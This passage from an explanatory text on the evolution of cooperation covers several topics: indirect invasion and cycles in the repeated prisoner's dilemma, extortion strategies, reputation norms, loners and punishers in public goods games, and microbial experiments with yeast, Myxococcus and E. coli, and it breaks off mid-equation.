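The outcome of the invasion depends on how many tit-for-tat players are left. In the replicator equation for these three strategies, tit-for-tat grows whenever some defectors are present and its share is above 1/18. Suppose its share has drifted down to 10% when a few defectors arrive. The defectors exploit the unconditional cooperators and grow to about 79% of the population. By then few unconditional cooperators are left to exploit, and tit-for-tat players earn more from one another than the defectors earn. The defectors die out, leaving a population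 that is about 99% tit-for-tat. If tit-for-tat had fallen below 1/18 before the defectors arrived, defection would have taken over permanently.

Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, considered populations of 100 with occasional errors. These errors speed up the invasion of tit-for-tat by unconditional cooperators, who invade easily because they do not get into cycles of retaliation. Defectors then quickly undermine them.

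### No strategy is safe for good

Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that no pure strategy, meaning one that never randomises, is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if another round is likely enough. This is because every strategy includes instructions for situations that never arise when it plays against itself. A mutant that differs only in those instructions behaves like the residents and earns the same payoff. A second mutant may then create one of these situations and gain from the first mutant's different response.

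*In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) shows that every equilibrium is open to indirect invasion when δ, the probability of another round, is high enough. In an indirect invasion, a neutral mutant drifts into the population and gives another mutant an advantage.

Defection is open to indirect invasion too. "Suspicious" tit-for-tat defects first and then copies its partner, so among constant defectors it behaves just as they do. A newcomer that cooperates in the first two rounds and then plays tit-for-tat can establish lasting cooperation with it. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the newcomer earns 17 against a suspicious player and −1.9 against a constant defector, so it can invade once suspicious players make up about 10% of the population. By comparison, unconditional cooperators have to drift to 63% of a tit-for-tat population before defectors can invade.

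In their 2018 paper, García and van Veelen describe simulations that put almost no limit on what a strategy can do. Each strategy was a small machine with internal states and rules for moving between them, and mutations could add, remove or rewire the states. Each payoff was 1 higher than in the example, and δ was 0.75. Populations that started with constant defection repeatedly moved to cooperation and back. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the changes between equilibria in populations above 500, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000. They conclude that smarter strategies would not end the cycles, because the theory covers every deterministic strategy.

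### How much of the time a population cooperates

An unstable population can still cooperate most of the time. In *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) studied constant cooperation, constant defection and tit-for-tat in finite populations, with a slightly reduced payoff for tit-for-tat because it is more complex. The populations cycled from defection to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation and back to defection, yet the long-run average could be entirely tit-for-tat.

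The running example, without the extra cost, shows how this can happen. Suppose new strategies are so rare that each one either takes over or disappears before the next appears, and fitness is e to the power of the average payoff per round. A population of 20 then spends about 72% of its time as all tit-for-tat, 5% as all unconditional cooperators and 24% as all defectors. It therefore cooperates about 76% of the time, compared with about 83% for a population of 100. The larger population leaves tit-for-tat less often because a neutral newcomer takes over a population of size N with probability only 1/N. The chance of escaping from defection also falls as N grows, but more slowly.

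Cooperation also depends on how often agents mutate. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated agents that remember one or two rounds and imitate more successful agents, but sometimes mutate by adopting a random new strategy instead. Populations of 100 often got stuck at low payoffs. With 1,000 agents, strong selection and a cost of cooperating equal to 95% of the benefit, a population spent more time defecting than cooperating if fewer than 0.01% of updates were random. It cooperated nearly all the time when 0.5% to 5% were random, but above that range randomness overwhelmed selection.

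Nowak's explanation fits the worked example. Cooperation usually collapses because reciprocators drift towards too much leniency, and in a large population frequent mutation slows this drift by maintaining a variety of strategies. In the example, a steady supply of defectors has a similar effect. As soon as tit-for-tat's share falls a little below 37%, a small rise in defection removes some unconditional cooperators and increases tit-for-tat's share again.

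As in the earlier simulations, no single strategy is stable, but cooperation stays high as the mix of strategies changes. The paper is a recent preprint, and its result depends on how new strategies arise. A new strategy's probability of cooperating after a given outcome is often close to 0 or 1. When these probabilities are spread evenly instead, the process is far less effective.

### Which strategies a model permits

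The standard set of three strategies consists of tit-for-tat, constant cooperation and constant defection. The first two cooperate with each other, so even if payoffs had no effect, two thirds of the agents would be cooperators on average. García and Traulsen argue that modellers should include all strategies of the same complexity and let selection determine which ones matter. Eight deterministic strategies use a fixed first move and the partner's last move. They include the standard three, suspicious tit-for-tat, and a strategy that cooperates once and then always defects.

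García and Traulsen simulated the repeated game with these payoffs and found that populations with the full set of strategies cooperated somewhat less than those with the usual three, though reciprocity still evolved. Under moderate selection, a strategy that modellers would normally leave out, cooperating once and then always defecting, could become as common as constant defection.

The 76% and 83% above probably overstate how much cooperation to expect, because they come from a set that favours cooperators. The evidence that cycles exist is stronger, because García and van Veelen found them with an almost unrestricted set and also derived the routes out of equilibrium mathematically.

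### Extortion

In 2012 the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson found strategies for the endlessly repeated game that fix how the two players' payoffs are related, whatever the partner does. Some of these, which they called extortion strategies, guarantee their user a larger share of the gains.

One such strategy for b = 3 and c = 1 cooperates with probability 5/7 after the partner has cooperated and never after the partner has defected. If the partner cooperates in a share y of all rounds, the extortioner therefore cooperates in 5y/7 of them. Their average payoffs per round are

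- for the extortioner: 3y − 5y/7 = 16y/7
- for the partner: 3(5y/7) − y = 8y/7

The extortioner earns twice as much as the partner for every y. The partner's payoff rises with y, so a partner who wants to earn as much as possible should always cooperate, even though the extortioner gains twice as much.

In an evolving population, extortioners also meet each other, which limits their spread. Two extortioners each cooperate 5/7 as often as the other, which is possible only if neither cooperates in the long run, so both earn 0. In a large population of unconditional cooperators, extortioners spread at first because they earn 2.29 per round while the residents earn 2. They stop spreading at 20% of the population, because beyond that they meet each other so often that the cooperators earn more. Extortioners cannot invade a population playing tit-for-tat, because it copies their occasional defections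 until cooperation breaks down, so they earn 0 while the residents earn 2.

Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin showed in 2013 that extortion loses in all but the smallest populations. In a population of one extortioner and one unconditional cooperator, the extortioner never meets its own kind and always earns twice as much as its only rival. The strategies that do well in larger populations also fix the relation between the two players' payoffs, but they are generous, meaning that a player using one accepts more of the loss than its partner when cooperation is incomplete. García and van Veelen note that extortion can still help a population move from defection to cooperation but is never a stable outcome.

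Christian Hilbe and colleagues distinguish between partner and rival strategies. A partner strategy cooperates fully with its own kind and never lets an opponent earn more than the reward for mutual cooperation. A rival strategy never earns less than its opponent, even if both end up with very little. Generous tit-for-tat is a partner as long as it is not too generous, while constant defection and extortion are rivals. Tit-for-tat is both if the game is endless and free of mistakes.

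Large populations tend to favour partner strategies, because success there depends mainly on how much an agent earns across many meetings. Very small populations favour rival strategies, because holding down a competitor's earnings is almost as good as earning more oneself. All these agents must keep playing the same opponent until the game ends, and an extortioner would be in a weaker position if its victims could leave.

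### When payoffs evolve

The models so far hold b and c fixed. Stewart and Plotkin let them evolve together with the strategies in a paper of 2014, *Collapse of cooperation in evolving games*. They assumed a trade-off, so that a larger benefit comes with a larger cost. Cooperation can then undermine itself in four steps:

1. Most agents cooperate, so their success depends on b − c, the reward for mutual cooperation.
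2. Selection favours changes that increase b − c, even if they also raise c/b.
3. As c/b rises, fewer cooperative strategies can resist invasion, and more defecting ones can.
4. Defectors take over, and the population no longer obtains the larger reward that cooperation would now bring.

Suppose that each additional unit of benefit costs 0.9. If b grows from 3 to 13, c grows from 1 to 10. Mutual cooperation then yields 3 per round instead of 2, but c/b rises from 0.33 to 0.77. With δ = 0.9, defectors can invade once tit-for-tat's share of the population drops below 85%, rather than 37%. The greatest generosity that still resists constant defection falls from 63% to 15%.

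Stewart and Plotkin found that the average payoff in a population can decline while the potential reward for cooperation increases. The result depends on the trade-off between b and c. If selection can raise b without raising c, the third step does not occur, and under some trade-offs the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Nowak's simulations also suggest that a high c/b does not necessarily end cooperation, which survived at ratios of up to 0.997 in populations of 1,000 and 10,000. But payoffs were fixed in those simulations, so they do not test whether a population could follow Stewart and Plotkin's path without collapsing.

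### Reputation

Direct reciprocity cannot work among agents who meet only once, but they can still help those who have helped others, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. Suppose each agent knows a stranger's record with probability q and helps unless it knows that the stranger is a defector. A defector then receives b only when its record is unknown, so it earns b(1 − q) per meeting, while an established helper earns b − c. Reputation therefore protects cooperation when q > c/b, which has the same form as the conditions for relatedness and repetition.

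The difficult part is deciding what counts as a good record. If every refusal to help damages an agent's reputation, agents who refuse to help defectors are penalised too. A norm known as stern judging avoids this by taking the recipient's reputation into account. Under this norm, agents earn a good reputation by helping good agents and refusing bad ones, and a bad reputation by doing the reverse. This works well if everyone agrees on every agent's reputation.

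When observers form their opinions separately, one error can spread. Suppose Bob wrongly believes that Carl is bad, while Dana thinks he is good. If Ann helps Carl, Bob will disapprove of her and Dana will approve. Bob and Dana now disagree about Ann as well, and they will draw opposite conclusions about whoever deals with her next.

Suppose that everyone sees every act, judges each agent by its latest act and gets 1% of judgements wrong. Two observers who start in complete agreement will agree on about 75% of agents after 17 rounds of judging. After 100 rounds they will agree on about 51%, which is so close to the 50% expected by chance that their opinions are almost useless. Defectors then receive help as often as anyone else without giving any, so they spread. Hilbe and colleagues showed in 2018 that errors under private judgement also undermine several other norms that work well when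 reputations are public. A shared public record prevents this disagreement. A norm of approving every act of help also prevents it when help is given, because observers who disagree about the recipient can still agree about the helper.

Even with public reputations, norms can drift as strategies do. There are 16 possible norms that judge an agent by whether it helped and whether the recipient was good or bad. García and Traulsen compare two versions of a model with 50 agents. In the first, everyone uses stern judging and only the rule for whom to help can evolve. In the second, agents inherit one of the 16 norms together with one of four helping rules, which gives 64 combinations. Cooperation is high in the first version and collapses in the second. Agents with the same helping rule but different norms can earn the same payoff, so norms replace one another by chance, and the norm that had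 kept defectors out is replaced too.

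## Leaving, choosing partners and punishing

In the models so far, agents have to deal with whoever they meet. Many real agents can instead stay out of a joint project, leave a bad partner for a better one, or stay and punish defection.

### The optional public goods game

A public goods game is a prisoner's dilemma for groups. Each member can pay 1 unit into a pool, the pool grows by a factor r, and all members share it equally, including those who paid nothing. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002), in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, added loners, who stay out and live on a fixed income σ. From time to time, N random agents receive an invitation to play. If S of them accept and n of those contribute, the payoffs are

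- for a free rider: rn/S
- for a contributor: rn/S − 1
- for a loner: σ

An agent who accepts when nobody else does also gets σ. The model assumes that σ is greater than 0, the payoff for everyone in a group of only free riders, and less than r − 1, the payoff for everyone in a group of only contributors. Agents remember nothing and cannot recognise free riders, and they choose their strategy before they know who else will play.

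With N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, each strategy gives way to another once it is common. In a population of contributors, everyone earns 2, but a free rider among four contributors earns 2.4, so free riders spread. Once free riders are the majority, they earn close to 0 and loners earn 1, so loners spread. When nearly everyone is a loner, the few agents who accept usually play in pairs. Two contributors who meet earn 2 each, more than a loner earns, so contributors spread again.

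Players in small groups gain by contributing because each contributor gets back r/S of its own unit. With r = 3, that is 1.5 units in a pair but only 0.6 in a group of five. A free rider still earns more than the contributor it is paired with (1.5 against 0.5). But if half the players contribute, contributors average 1.25 across all pairs and free riders 0.75, because only contributors can be in a pair where both players contribute.

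If z is the share of loners, a contributor's average payoff minus a free rider's is

(r/N)(1 − zᴺ)/(1 − z) − 1 − (r − 1)zᴺ⁻¹

This is the average of r/S − 1 over all possible groups, counting zero when no group forms. In the example, it is positive when loners make up more than 46% of the population. If r is 2 or less, the average is never positive, because even in a pair a contributor gets back no more from its own contribution than it put in. Hauert and colleagues found that loners then prevail for long periods, with short bursts of cooperation in between.

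### Income over the cycle

Cooperation keeps returning in this model, but in the long run the population earns no more on average than loners do. Under the replicator equation, the loners' share grows at a rate equal to σ, a loner's income, minus the population's average income. When r is above 2, the shares of the three strategies move in a closed loop. The loners' share ends each loop where it began, so σ minus average income must average zero over the loop. The long-run average income is therefore exactly σ, which is 1 in the example, although a population of contributors would earn 2.

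When the game is compulsory, free riders take over and everyone earns 0. Letting agents stay out raises earnings to 1 unit per agent, which is what they would earn if there were no joint project.

Hauert and colleagues found that agents on a grid can do even worse. With σ = 1 and the option to stay out, their average income is less than σ when r is only a little above 2. Contributors survive whenever r is above 2, but if agents cannot stay out, contributors survive only when r is above about 3.9. When r is above about 4.2, loners die out because agents earn more by joining.

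The loners' safe income matters too. In the model of *Freedom to choose between public resources promotes cooperation*, agents who leave one public goods game can only join another, so the result depends on the starting point, and defection can take over every game at once. Inglis, Biernaskie and colleagues (2016) found in *Presence of a loner strain maintains cooperation and diversity* that a loner strain can keep cooperation going among bacteria.

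### An experiment with students

Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003), in *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game*, tested the cycle with 280 students in 20 groups of 14. In each of 57 rounds, a computer picked six players from a group. Each could take a safe €1.25 or join the game and then decide whether to contribute €1.25. The computer multiplied the pool by 3.6 and divided it among those who had joined. Everyone was anonymous.

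For the first seven rounds, the screen showed invented decisions instead of the students' own, so that one strategy seemed the most common. In round eight, the students mostly chose the strategy that the model predicts will come next. They stayed out if free riding had seemed the most common, contributed if staying out had, and free rode if contributing had. In the 50 rounds without manipulation, changes in the most common strategy followed the predicted order significantly more often than the reverse order.

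Over the last 30 rounds, about 32% of choices were to stay out, 30% to contribute and 38% to free ride. The model predicts at least 42% loners, so the students took more risks than expected. Free riders earned an average of €1.46 per round and contributors €1.32, which was not significantly different from the loners' €1.25. Six contributors would have earned €3.25 each. The experiment therefore supports both of the theory's predictions, that cooperation lasts and that players gain little from it.

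### Walking away and keeping others out

Agents can also leave one partner for another, rather than give up on joint projects altogether as loners do. Suppose 80 cooperators and 20 defectors form random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma with b = 3 and c = 1. Anyone who meets a defector leaves and finds a new partner among the others who are free. Pairs of cooperators stay together, so defectors make up a growing share of the agents looking for partners. A defector's chance of meeting a cooperator falls from 81% in the first round to 46% in the second and 33% in the third. After three rounds, the average cooperator has earned slightly more in total than the average defector (4.80 against 4.78), and its lead then grows.

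This form of assortment requires no memory of individuals or knowledge of strangers. It weakens if good pairs often break up by accident, because defectors find new victims, or if new partners are hard to find, because a cooperator that leaves its partner spends many rounds without one.

*Is cooperation viable in mobile organisms?* (Aktipis, 2011) simulated a similar rule in groups. Agents stayed where returns were high and left where they were low, and cooperators had an advantage when agents demanded high returns. *Sustained cooperation by running away from bad behavior* reports an experiment in which people could move to a new neighbourhood at any time but could not identify anyone or find out how people behaved there. Cooperation nevertheless lasted a long time, and cooperators tended to end up together.

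Leaving a group does not stop defectors from following. Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014), in *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*, simulated groups whose prospective members have reputations. When anyone could join, cooperation did not last, even though agents could choose whether to take part. It lasted when a newcomer needed every member's approval. In this model, being able to refuse others did more to sustain cooperation than being able to stay out.

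### Plants that cut off their bacteria

When agents can choose among several partners, the partners have to compete to be chosen, as sellers compete for customers. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish but sometimes cheat by eating the protective mucus instead. Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* that the larger fish respond by fleeing or going to another cleaner.

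Legumes cannot leave their partners, but they can cut off their partners' supplies. Soybean roots form small swellings called nodules, which house bacteria known as rhizobia. The bacteria fix nitrogen, which means they turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them. Fixing nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could use to reproduce. Several strains usually share one plant, so a strain that fixes nothing could live off the others' work.

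In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues tested whether soybeans prevent this. They replaced the air around the roots of whole plants, half of a plant's roots, or single nodules with a mixture of argon and oxygen, which cut nitrogen fixation to about 1% of normal. In each case, the bacteria that could not fix nitrogen had about half the reproductive success of those that could. The likely cause is a reduced oxygen supply, because oxygen levels inside the affected nodules fell within 48 hours.

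The bacteria might instead have run short of nitrogen themselves. The team considered this unlikely because it estimated that even 1% of normal fixation would have let the bacteria quadruple during the ten-day test on single nodules. Kiers, Rousseau and Denison later found in *Measured sanctions* (2006) that plants punish according to how much nitrogen the bacteria fix.

Less helpful strains of rhizobia still persist in nature. The plant penalises whole nodules, so a strain that fixes no nitrogen may escape the full penalty by sharing a nodule with a strain that does fix it. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* reports that nodules with intermediate fixation rates received only partial sanctions. Some rhizobia also obtained more resources by interfering with the plant's hormone signals.

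### Fines and who pays for them

A soybean plant probably saves resources when it cuts off a useless nodule, but punishers usually lose something when they punish a free rider. In *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007), punishers contribute to the pool and then fine every free rider in their group. Each fine takes 1 unit from the free rider and 0.3 from the punisher.

With r = 3, a free rider in a group of five saves 1 unit but loses the 0.6 that its own contribution would have returned, so it gains 0.4. A single fine outweighs that gain. A lone free rider among four punishers receives 2.4 from the pool and loses 4 to fines, ending with −1.6. Punishment therefore keeps free riders out once punishers are common.

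Punishers do worse than contributors who leave the fining to others. In a group of two punishers, one ordinary contributor and two free riders, each receives 1.8 from the pool. After contributions, fines and the cost of fining, the free riders have −0.2 each, the punishers 0.2 each and the ordinary contributor 0.8. Biologists and economists call this second-order free riding, because the contributor helps to provide the public good but not the punishment that protects it. If an outside authority enforced a contract, it would bear the cost of punishing, but someone would still have to fund the authority.

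Punishers and ordinary contributors earn the same when there are no free riders, so ordinary contributors can spread by drift until free riders can return. Unconditional cooperators undermine tit-for-tat in the same way.

### How the freedom to leave helps punishers

Punishers also have trouble becoming established among free riders. One punisher among four free riders pays for four fines and ends up with −1.6, while the free riders end up with −0.4 each. But among loners, a first punisher has nobody to play with and earns the same safe income as everyone else. Once there are two punishers, each earns 2 whenever they play together.

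In the 2007 model, this lets punishers become established in a population of free riders. New strategies are again so rare that they arrive one at a time. In a population of 100, a single loner among free riders takes over about 25% of the time and a single punisher among loners about 7%, compared with 1% for a newcomer with no advantage. Ordinary contributors can replace punishers only by drift, so punishers usually last a long time once established.

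The table shows the percentage of time the population spends with each strategy. The last column shows the average income if contributors and punishers earn 2, loners 1 and free riders 0.

| Version of the game | Punishers | Ordinary contributors | Free riders | Loners | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory, with fines | 0 | 0 | 100 | – | 0 |
| Optional, no fines | – | 39 | 13 | 48 | 1.26 |
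| Optional, with fines | 72 | 14 | 5 | 9 | 1.81 |
| Optional, with fines for loners too | 40 | 24 | 8 | 28 | 1.56 |

Without fines, average income is 1.26, above the loners' income of 1. The exact equality between these two incomes in the earlier model therefore depends on the replicator equation and need not hold in a finite population with rare newcomers.

Fining loners makes punishment more stable once it exists but harder to establish, and cooperation declines overall. Fining contributors who do not punish makes little difference, because punishers, ordinary contributors and free riders are rarely present together.

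These results assume that newcomers are rare. If newcomers are common, punishers can also prevail in the compulsory game, because a steady supply of free riders gives punishers an advantage over ordinary contributors, who do not deter them. With some public goods, such as a stable climate, nobody can opt out.

Experiments with people give mixed support. Hauert and colleagues cite one in which participants chose between a group with fines and a group without. They came to prefer the group with fines, though most took a few rounds to do so. In another experiment, on trust between pairs of players, the threat of punishment reduced cooperation.

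### What else punishment can enforce

Punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, even a harmful one. Suppose a norm requires each member of a group of five to destroy 1 unit of their own income, and the other members fine anyone who refuses. Refusing saves 1 unit but costs 4 in fines, so the norm persists even though everyone would be better off without it.

Free riders can also fine cooperators. If the other four members of a group are free riders who fine anyone who contributes, a contributor loses 4 in fines as well as the 0.4 it loses by contributing. These fines protect free riding in the same way that fines on free riders protect cooperation in a population of punishers.

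The option to leave limits some of this harm. Members who destroy 1 unit each would do better as loners with an income of 1, so the norm survives only if they cannot leave or if the others fine them for leaving. Staying out of a group, one form of separateness, can therefore protect agents from the group's punishments as well as from free riders.

### Cooperation and total payoff

Punishment can use up more than it protects. Without fines, the five agents in the mixed group above would have earned 6 units together. The two punishers impose four fines, each removing 1.3 units in total, which leaves the group with 0.8 units, while five loners would have earned 5. The fines are worthwhile only if they prevent enough free riding later.

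In *Cooperation versus social welfare*, Han, Song and colleagues (2026) review this problem across the main mechanisms for cooperation. They define social welfare as the population's total payoff and conclude that trying to maximise cooperation can reduce welfare, because the mechanisms themselves use up some of the payoff.

For example, suppose that each of 100 agents adds b − c = 2 units to the total by cooperating. A system of inspections that uses up 20 units gets 95 agents to cooperate, for a net total of 170. A stricter system gets all 100 to cooperate but uses up 50 units, for a net total of 150. The last five cooperators add 10 units, but getting them to cooperate uses up another 30. Stricter enforcement increases the net total only if it uses up less than b − c for each additional cooperator.

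Mathematical models of institutions that pay for rewards or fines lead to similar conclusions. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) identifies cases in which the policy that produces the most cooperation, or the one that costs the least, does not produce the highest total payoff. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) finds that the best amount to spend per agent differs markedly depending on whether the aim is cooperation or welfare.

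Han, Duong and Perc found that institutional rewards and fines can produce similar levels of cooperation, but that rewards increase welfare under a much wider range of conditions. This is probably because rewards go to members of the population, whereas the fines modelled here go to no one. Both often worked best at moderate strength, so a population in which some agents still defect can be better off than one whose institutions have eliminated defection.

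## How cooperators and free riders coexist or collapse in microbes

Microbes offer the closest real test of the models above. Yeast can go through about ten generations a day, and researchers can delete the gene behind a single behaviour. Most of the models keep the number of agents constant and track only the share that uses each strategy, but real populations can shrink or die out.

Many microbes release substances that help any cell nearby, such as enzymes that digest food. Cells that produce such a substance are cooperators, and microbiologists usually call the free riders "cheaters".

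### Yeast that share their sugar

Baker's yeast prefers simple sugars such as glucose, but it can also live on sucrose, or table sugar. To do so, it makes invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into glucose and fructose outside the cell membrane. Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009), in *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, found that about 99% of these sugars drift away before the cell that made them can absorb them. Other cells can then use them, including cells that make no invertase.

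In one experiment, researchers grew normal yeast, which produces invertase, together with a strain that lacked the invertase gene. The cultures were well mixed, so producers had no lasting neighbours that could benefit more than other cells. Free riders spread when they were rare, but in most conditions producers did too, and the two strains settled into a stable mixture, as expected in a snowdrift game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Altering the cost of cooperation or the amount of glucose in the medium could change the outcome.

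Producers survive because they keep 1% of the sugar and because extra sugar matters most to a starving cell. Suppose a share x of the cells each produce 1 unit of sugar at a cost c. Every cell then gets 0.99x from the shared pool, and a producer gets 0.01 more. If growth were proportional to sugar, a producer's advantage would be 0.01 − c for every x, and one strain would always take over. Suppose instead that growth rises with the square root of the sugar a cell gets:

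- a producer grows at √(0.99x + 0.01) − c
- a free rider grows at √(0.99x)

With c = 0.02, a lone producer grows at 0.08 among free riders that do not grow at all. A lone free rider grows at 0.995 among producers that grow at 0.98. The two strains grow equally fast when about 6% of the cells are producers. The square root is only an illustration, but Gore and colleagues' model also relies on benefits that are not proportional to the amount of sugar.

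Normal yeast makes less invertase when glucose is plentiful. *Games microbes play*, a conference abstract about these experiments, calls this the best strategy for a snowdrift game because the cells cooperate only when competing with free riders. It also reports that spatial structure always helped the producers. Hauert and Doebeli's finding that a grid often reduced cooperation in simulated snowdrift games therefore does not carry over to this yeast.

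Free riders do not always reduce a population's growth. In *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) found that a mixture of producer and free-rider yeast could grow more than producers alone. One reason is that yeast uses glucose less efficiently when there is plenty of it.

### When population size changes too

In the earlier yeast experiments, every round of growth began with the same density of cells. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, let the density vary. They grew yeast on sucrose in 200-microlitre wells and each day diluted the culture 667-fold into fresh medium, however many cells it contained. The cells therefore had to double about 9.4 times a day to maintain their numbers. The two strains glowed in different colours, so a machine could count them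 separately.

Producers need one another even without free riders. If a culture starts with too few of them, they cannot release enough sugar to keep up with the dilution, and the culture dies out. With free riders present, population size and the share of producers affect each other in a loop:

1. In a dense population with many producers, sugar is plentiful. Free riders grow faster because they do not pay for the enzyme, and their share rises.
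2. The remaining producers release less sugar, so the population grows less and its density falls.
3. The next culture starts with fewer cells, and sugar stays scarce for longer. The 1% that producers keep is now worth more than the enzyme costs them, so their share rises.
4. When there are enough producers, sugar becomes plentiful again. The population recovers, and free riders regain their advantage.

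For five days, or about 50 generations, Sanchez and Gore followed 60 cultures that started with different cell densities and shares of producers. Cultures that started with enough cells spiralled towards a stable state with 57,800 cells per microlitre, of which 8.6% were producers.

Cultures that started with too few cells died out. Producers did better than free riders at such low densities, so their share rose even as the whole population shrank. The replicator equation describes only shares, so it would show the same rise if cooperation were successfully recovering.

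The free riders did little visible damage in normal conditions. Pure cultures of producers reached 59,600 cells per microlitre, only 3% more than mixed cultures. But when the experimenters diluted the cultures 32,000-fold for one day, all six pure cultures recovered and all six mixed cultures died out. In tests with ten different dilutions, mixed populations could withstand a shock only about a fifth as large as pure ones could.

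The number of producers explains most of this difference. A mixed culture at equilibrium contains about 5,000 producers per microlitre, a twelfth of the number in a pure culture. After a severe dilution, too few remain to release the sugar that all the cells need. The dilutions that the two cultures could withstand differed by less than twelvefold, probably because the producers' share of a mixed culture rises while sugar is scarce.

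Mixed populations could adapt if conditions worsened slowly. When the daily dilution rose from 667-fold to 1,739-fold in one step, only one of six mixed cultures survived. When it rose to 1,333-fold first and to 1,739-fold ten days later, all six survived. All the pure cultures survived both treatments.

### Bacteria that destroy their own population

*Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium, survives starvation by cooperating. Tens of thousands of starving cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body, where a small minority become tough spores and the rest die or remain ordinary cells. Some mutants form few spores on their own, but when mixed with cooperators, they form proportionally more spores than the cooperators do.

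In *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, Fiegna and Velicer (2003) put mixtures of cheaters and normal bacteria through several cycles of starvation, spore formation and regrowth. Some types of cheater persisted at high frequency, some died out while the normal bacteria survived, and some caused the whole population to collapse. According to *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (2024), cheaters have repeatedly spread quickly in laboratory experiments, sometimes with large population crashes or extinction.

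A simple calculation shows how a population can look healthy until shortly before it collapses. Suppose that

- cheaters start at 1% of the population and are always twice as likely as cooperators to become spores
- 1% of all cells become spores if everyone cooperates, and this proportion falls in line with the share of cooperators
- survivors can multiply a thousandfold before the next famine, up to the limit of the food supply.

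The population returns to full size after each of the first ten famines. By then, cheaters make up more than 90% of it, and too few cells form spores for regrowth to replace the losses. The population is at 10% of its full size after the thirteenth famine and about 1% after the fourteenth.

The calculation assumes that cheaters keep their advantage however common they become. In the yeast cultures, free riders lost theirs when sugar ran short, which let the producers recover. If *Myxococcus* cheaters also lose their advantage once they are common, cooperators can persist alongside them.

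Cooperators can also evolve defences. *The Limits of Our Explanation* (2024) describes an experiment in which continuous exploitation led to a cooperative strain that suppresses the cheaters, probably with an inhibiting substance. In another laboratory population, a single mutation restored the ability of a cheater's descendant to form spores on its own. This strain could also resist exploitation by its cheating ancestor.

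In *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017) studied engineered bacteria that needed a shared substance to survive a lethal stress. They found that a population collapse caused by cheaters could rescue cooperation if the environment divided the population into separate groups.

A population crash may favour cooperators in a population split into groups because it raises relatedness within each group. If each group starts from n randomly chosen cells, the relatedness r within groups is 1/n on average, so a crash that reduces the number of founders from 20 to 2 raises r from 0.05 to 0.5. Groups with only cheaters then die, while groups with only cooperators can grow back. A crash in a single well-mixed flask does not have this effect.

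### Three strains on a plate and in a flask

Mixing can also determine how many strains survive when none of them shares food. In 2002, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested this with three strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. One strain makes a toxin and is immune to it, although the few cells that release the toxin burst and die. The second is sensitive to the toxin, and the third is resistant.

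Each strain can displace one of the others, as in the game of rock, paper, scissors:

- The toxin makers kill the sensitive strain.
- The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, because the mutation that keeps the toxin out also makes it harder to absorb nutrients.
- The resistant strain outgrows the toxin makers, because it does not have to carry the toxin genes.

The team compared the strains' growth in pairs. Over a day in liquid, the resistant strain doubled 59% as many times as the sensitive strain and 191% as many times as the toxin makers.

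The team then grew all three strains together for a week, or about 66 generations. They placed droplets of the three strains in a pattern on plates of solid medium. Each day they pressed the plate onto velvet, then pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet, which preserved the pattern. All three strains stayed abundant on the plates. In shaken flasks of liquid, the sensitive strain and the toxin makers fell below detectable levels, leaving only the resistant strain.

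To test whether the difference came from growing on a surface rather than in liquid, the team pressed some plates onto the velvet several times at different angles, which scrambled the pattern. These plates gave nearly the same result as the flasks, so the difference came from mixing.

When a toxin-producing strain, a sensitive strain and a resistant strain grow on an undisturbed plate, each can lose ground to one neighbour and gain it from another, so patches of the three move across the surface as they displace one another. In a flask, the toxin reaches sensitive cells everywhere and kills them. Only the sensitive strain can outgrow the resistant one, so once it is gone, the resistant strain replaces the toxin makers.

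The experiment ended after a week because sensitive cells had begun to mutate into new resistant ones, so it does not show how long the three could have coexisted. In the team's computer simulations, coexistence could last much longer if cells interacted only with their neighbours. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007) simulated agents that move around in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games*. Three types coexisted below a threshold of mobility, but above it only one remained.

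Mixing does not always eliminate strains. The two yeast strains coexisted in well-mixed cultures because each has an advantage over the other when it is rare. In the *E. coli* experiment, no two strains can coexist without the third, so a well-mixed population that loses one strain then loses another.

### An objection from ecology

In *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) argue that researchers have applied cooperation games too broadly. The replicator equation assumes that strategies differ only in their payoffs from the game, so cooperators and defectors would grow equally fast if they did not interact. Tarnita and Traulsen expect many natural systems to violate this assumption.

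Yeast is their main example. A producer in sucrose can grow slowly on the 1% of the sugar it keeps, so on its own it does better than a free rider. They argue that coexistence surprised researchers only because those researchers relied on a theory that did not apply.

Their alternative is the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for competing species and for predators and prey. These equations track the number of each type. Let N be the total population, x the share of cooperators, and g₁ and g₂ the growth rates of cooperators and defectors when they do not interact. If f₁ and f₂ are their average payoffs from the game, the share of cooperators changes according to

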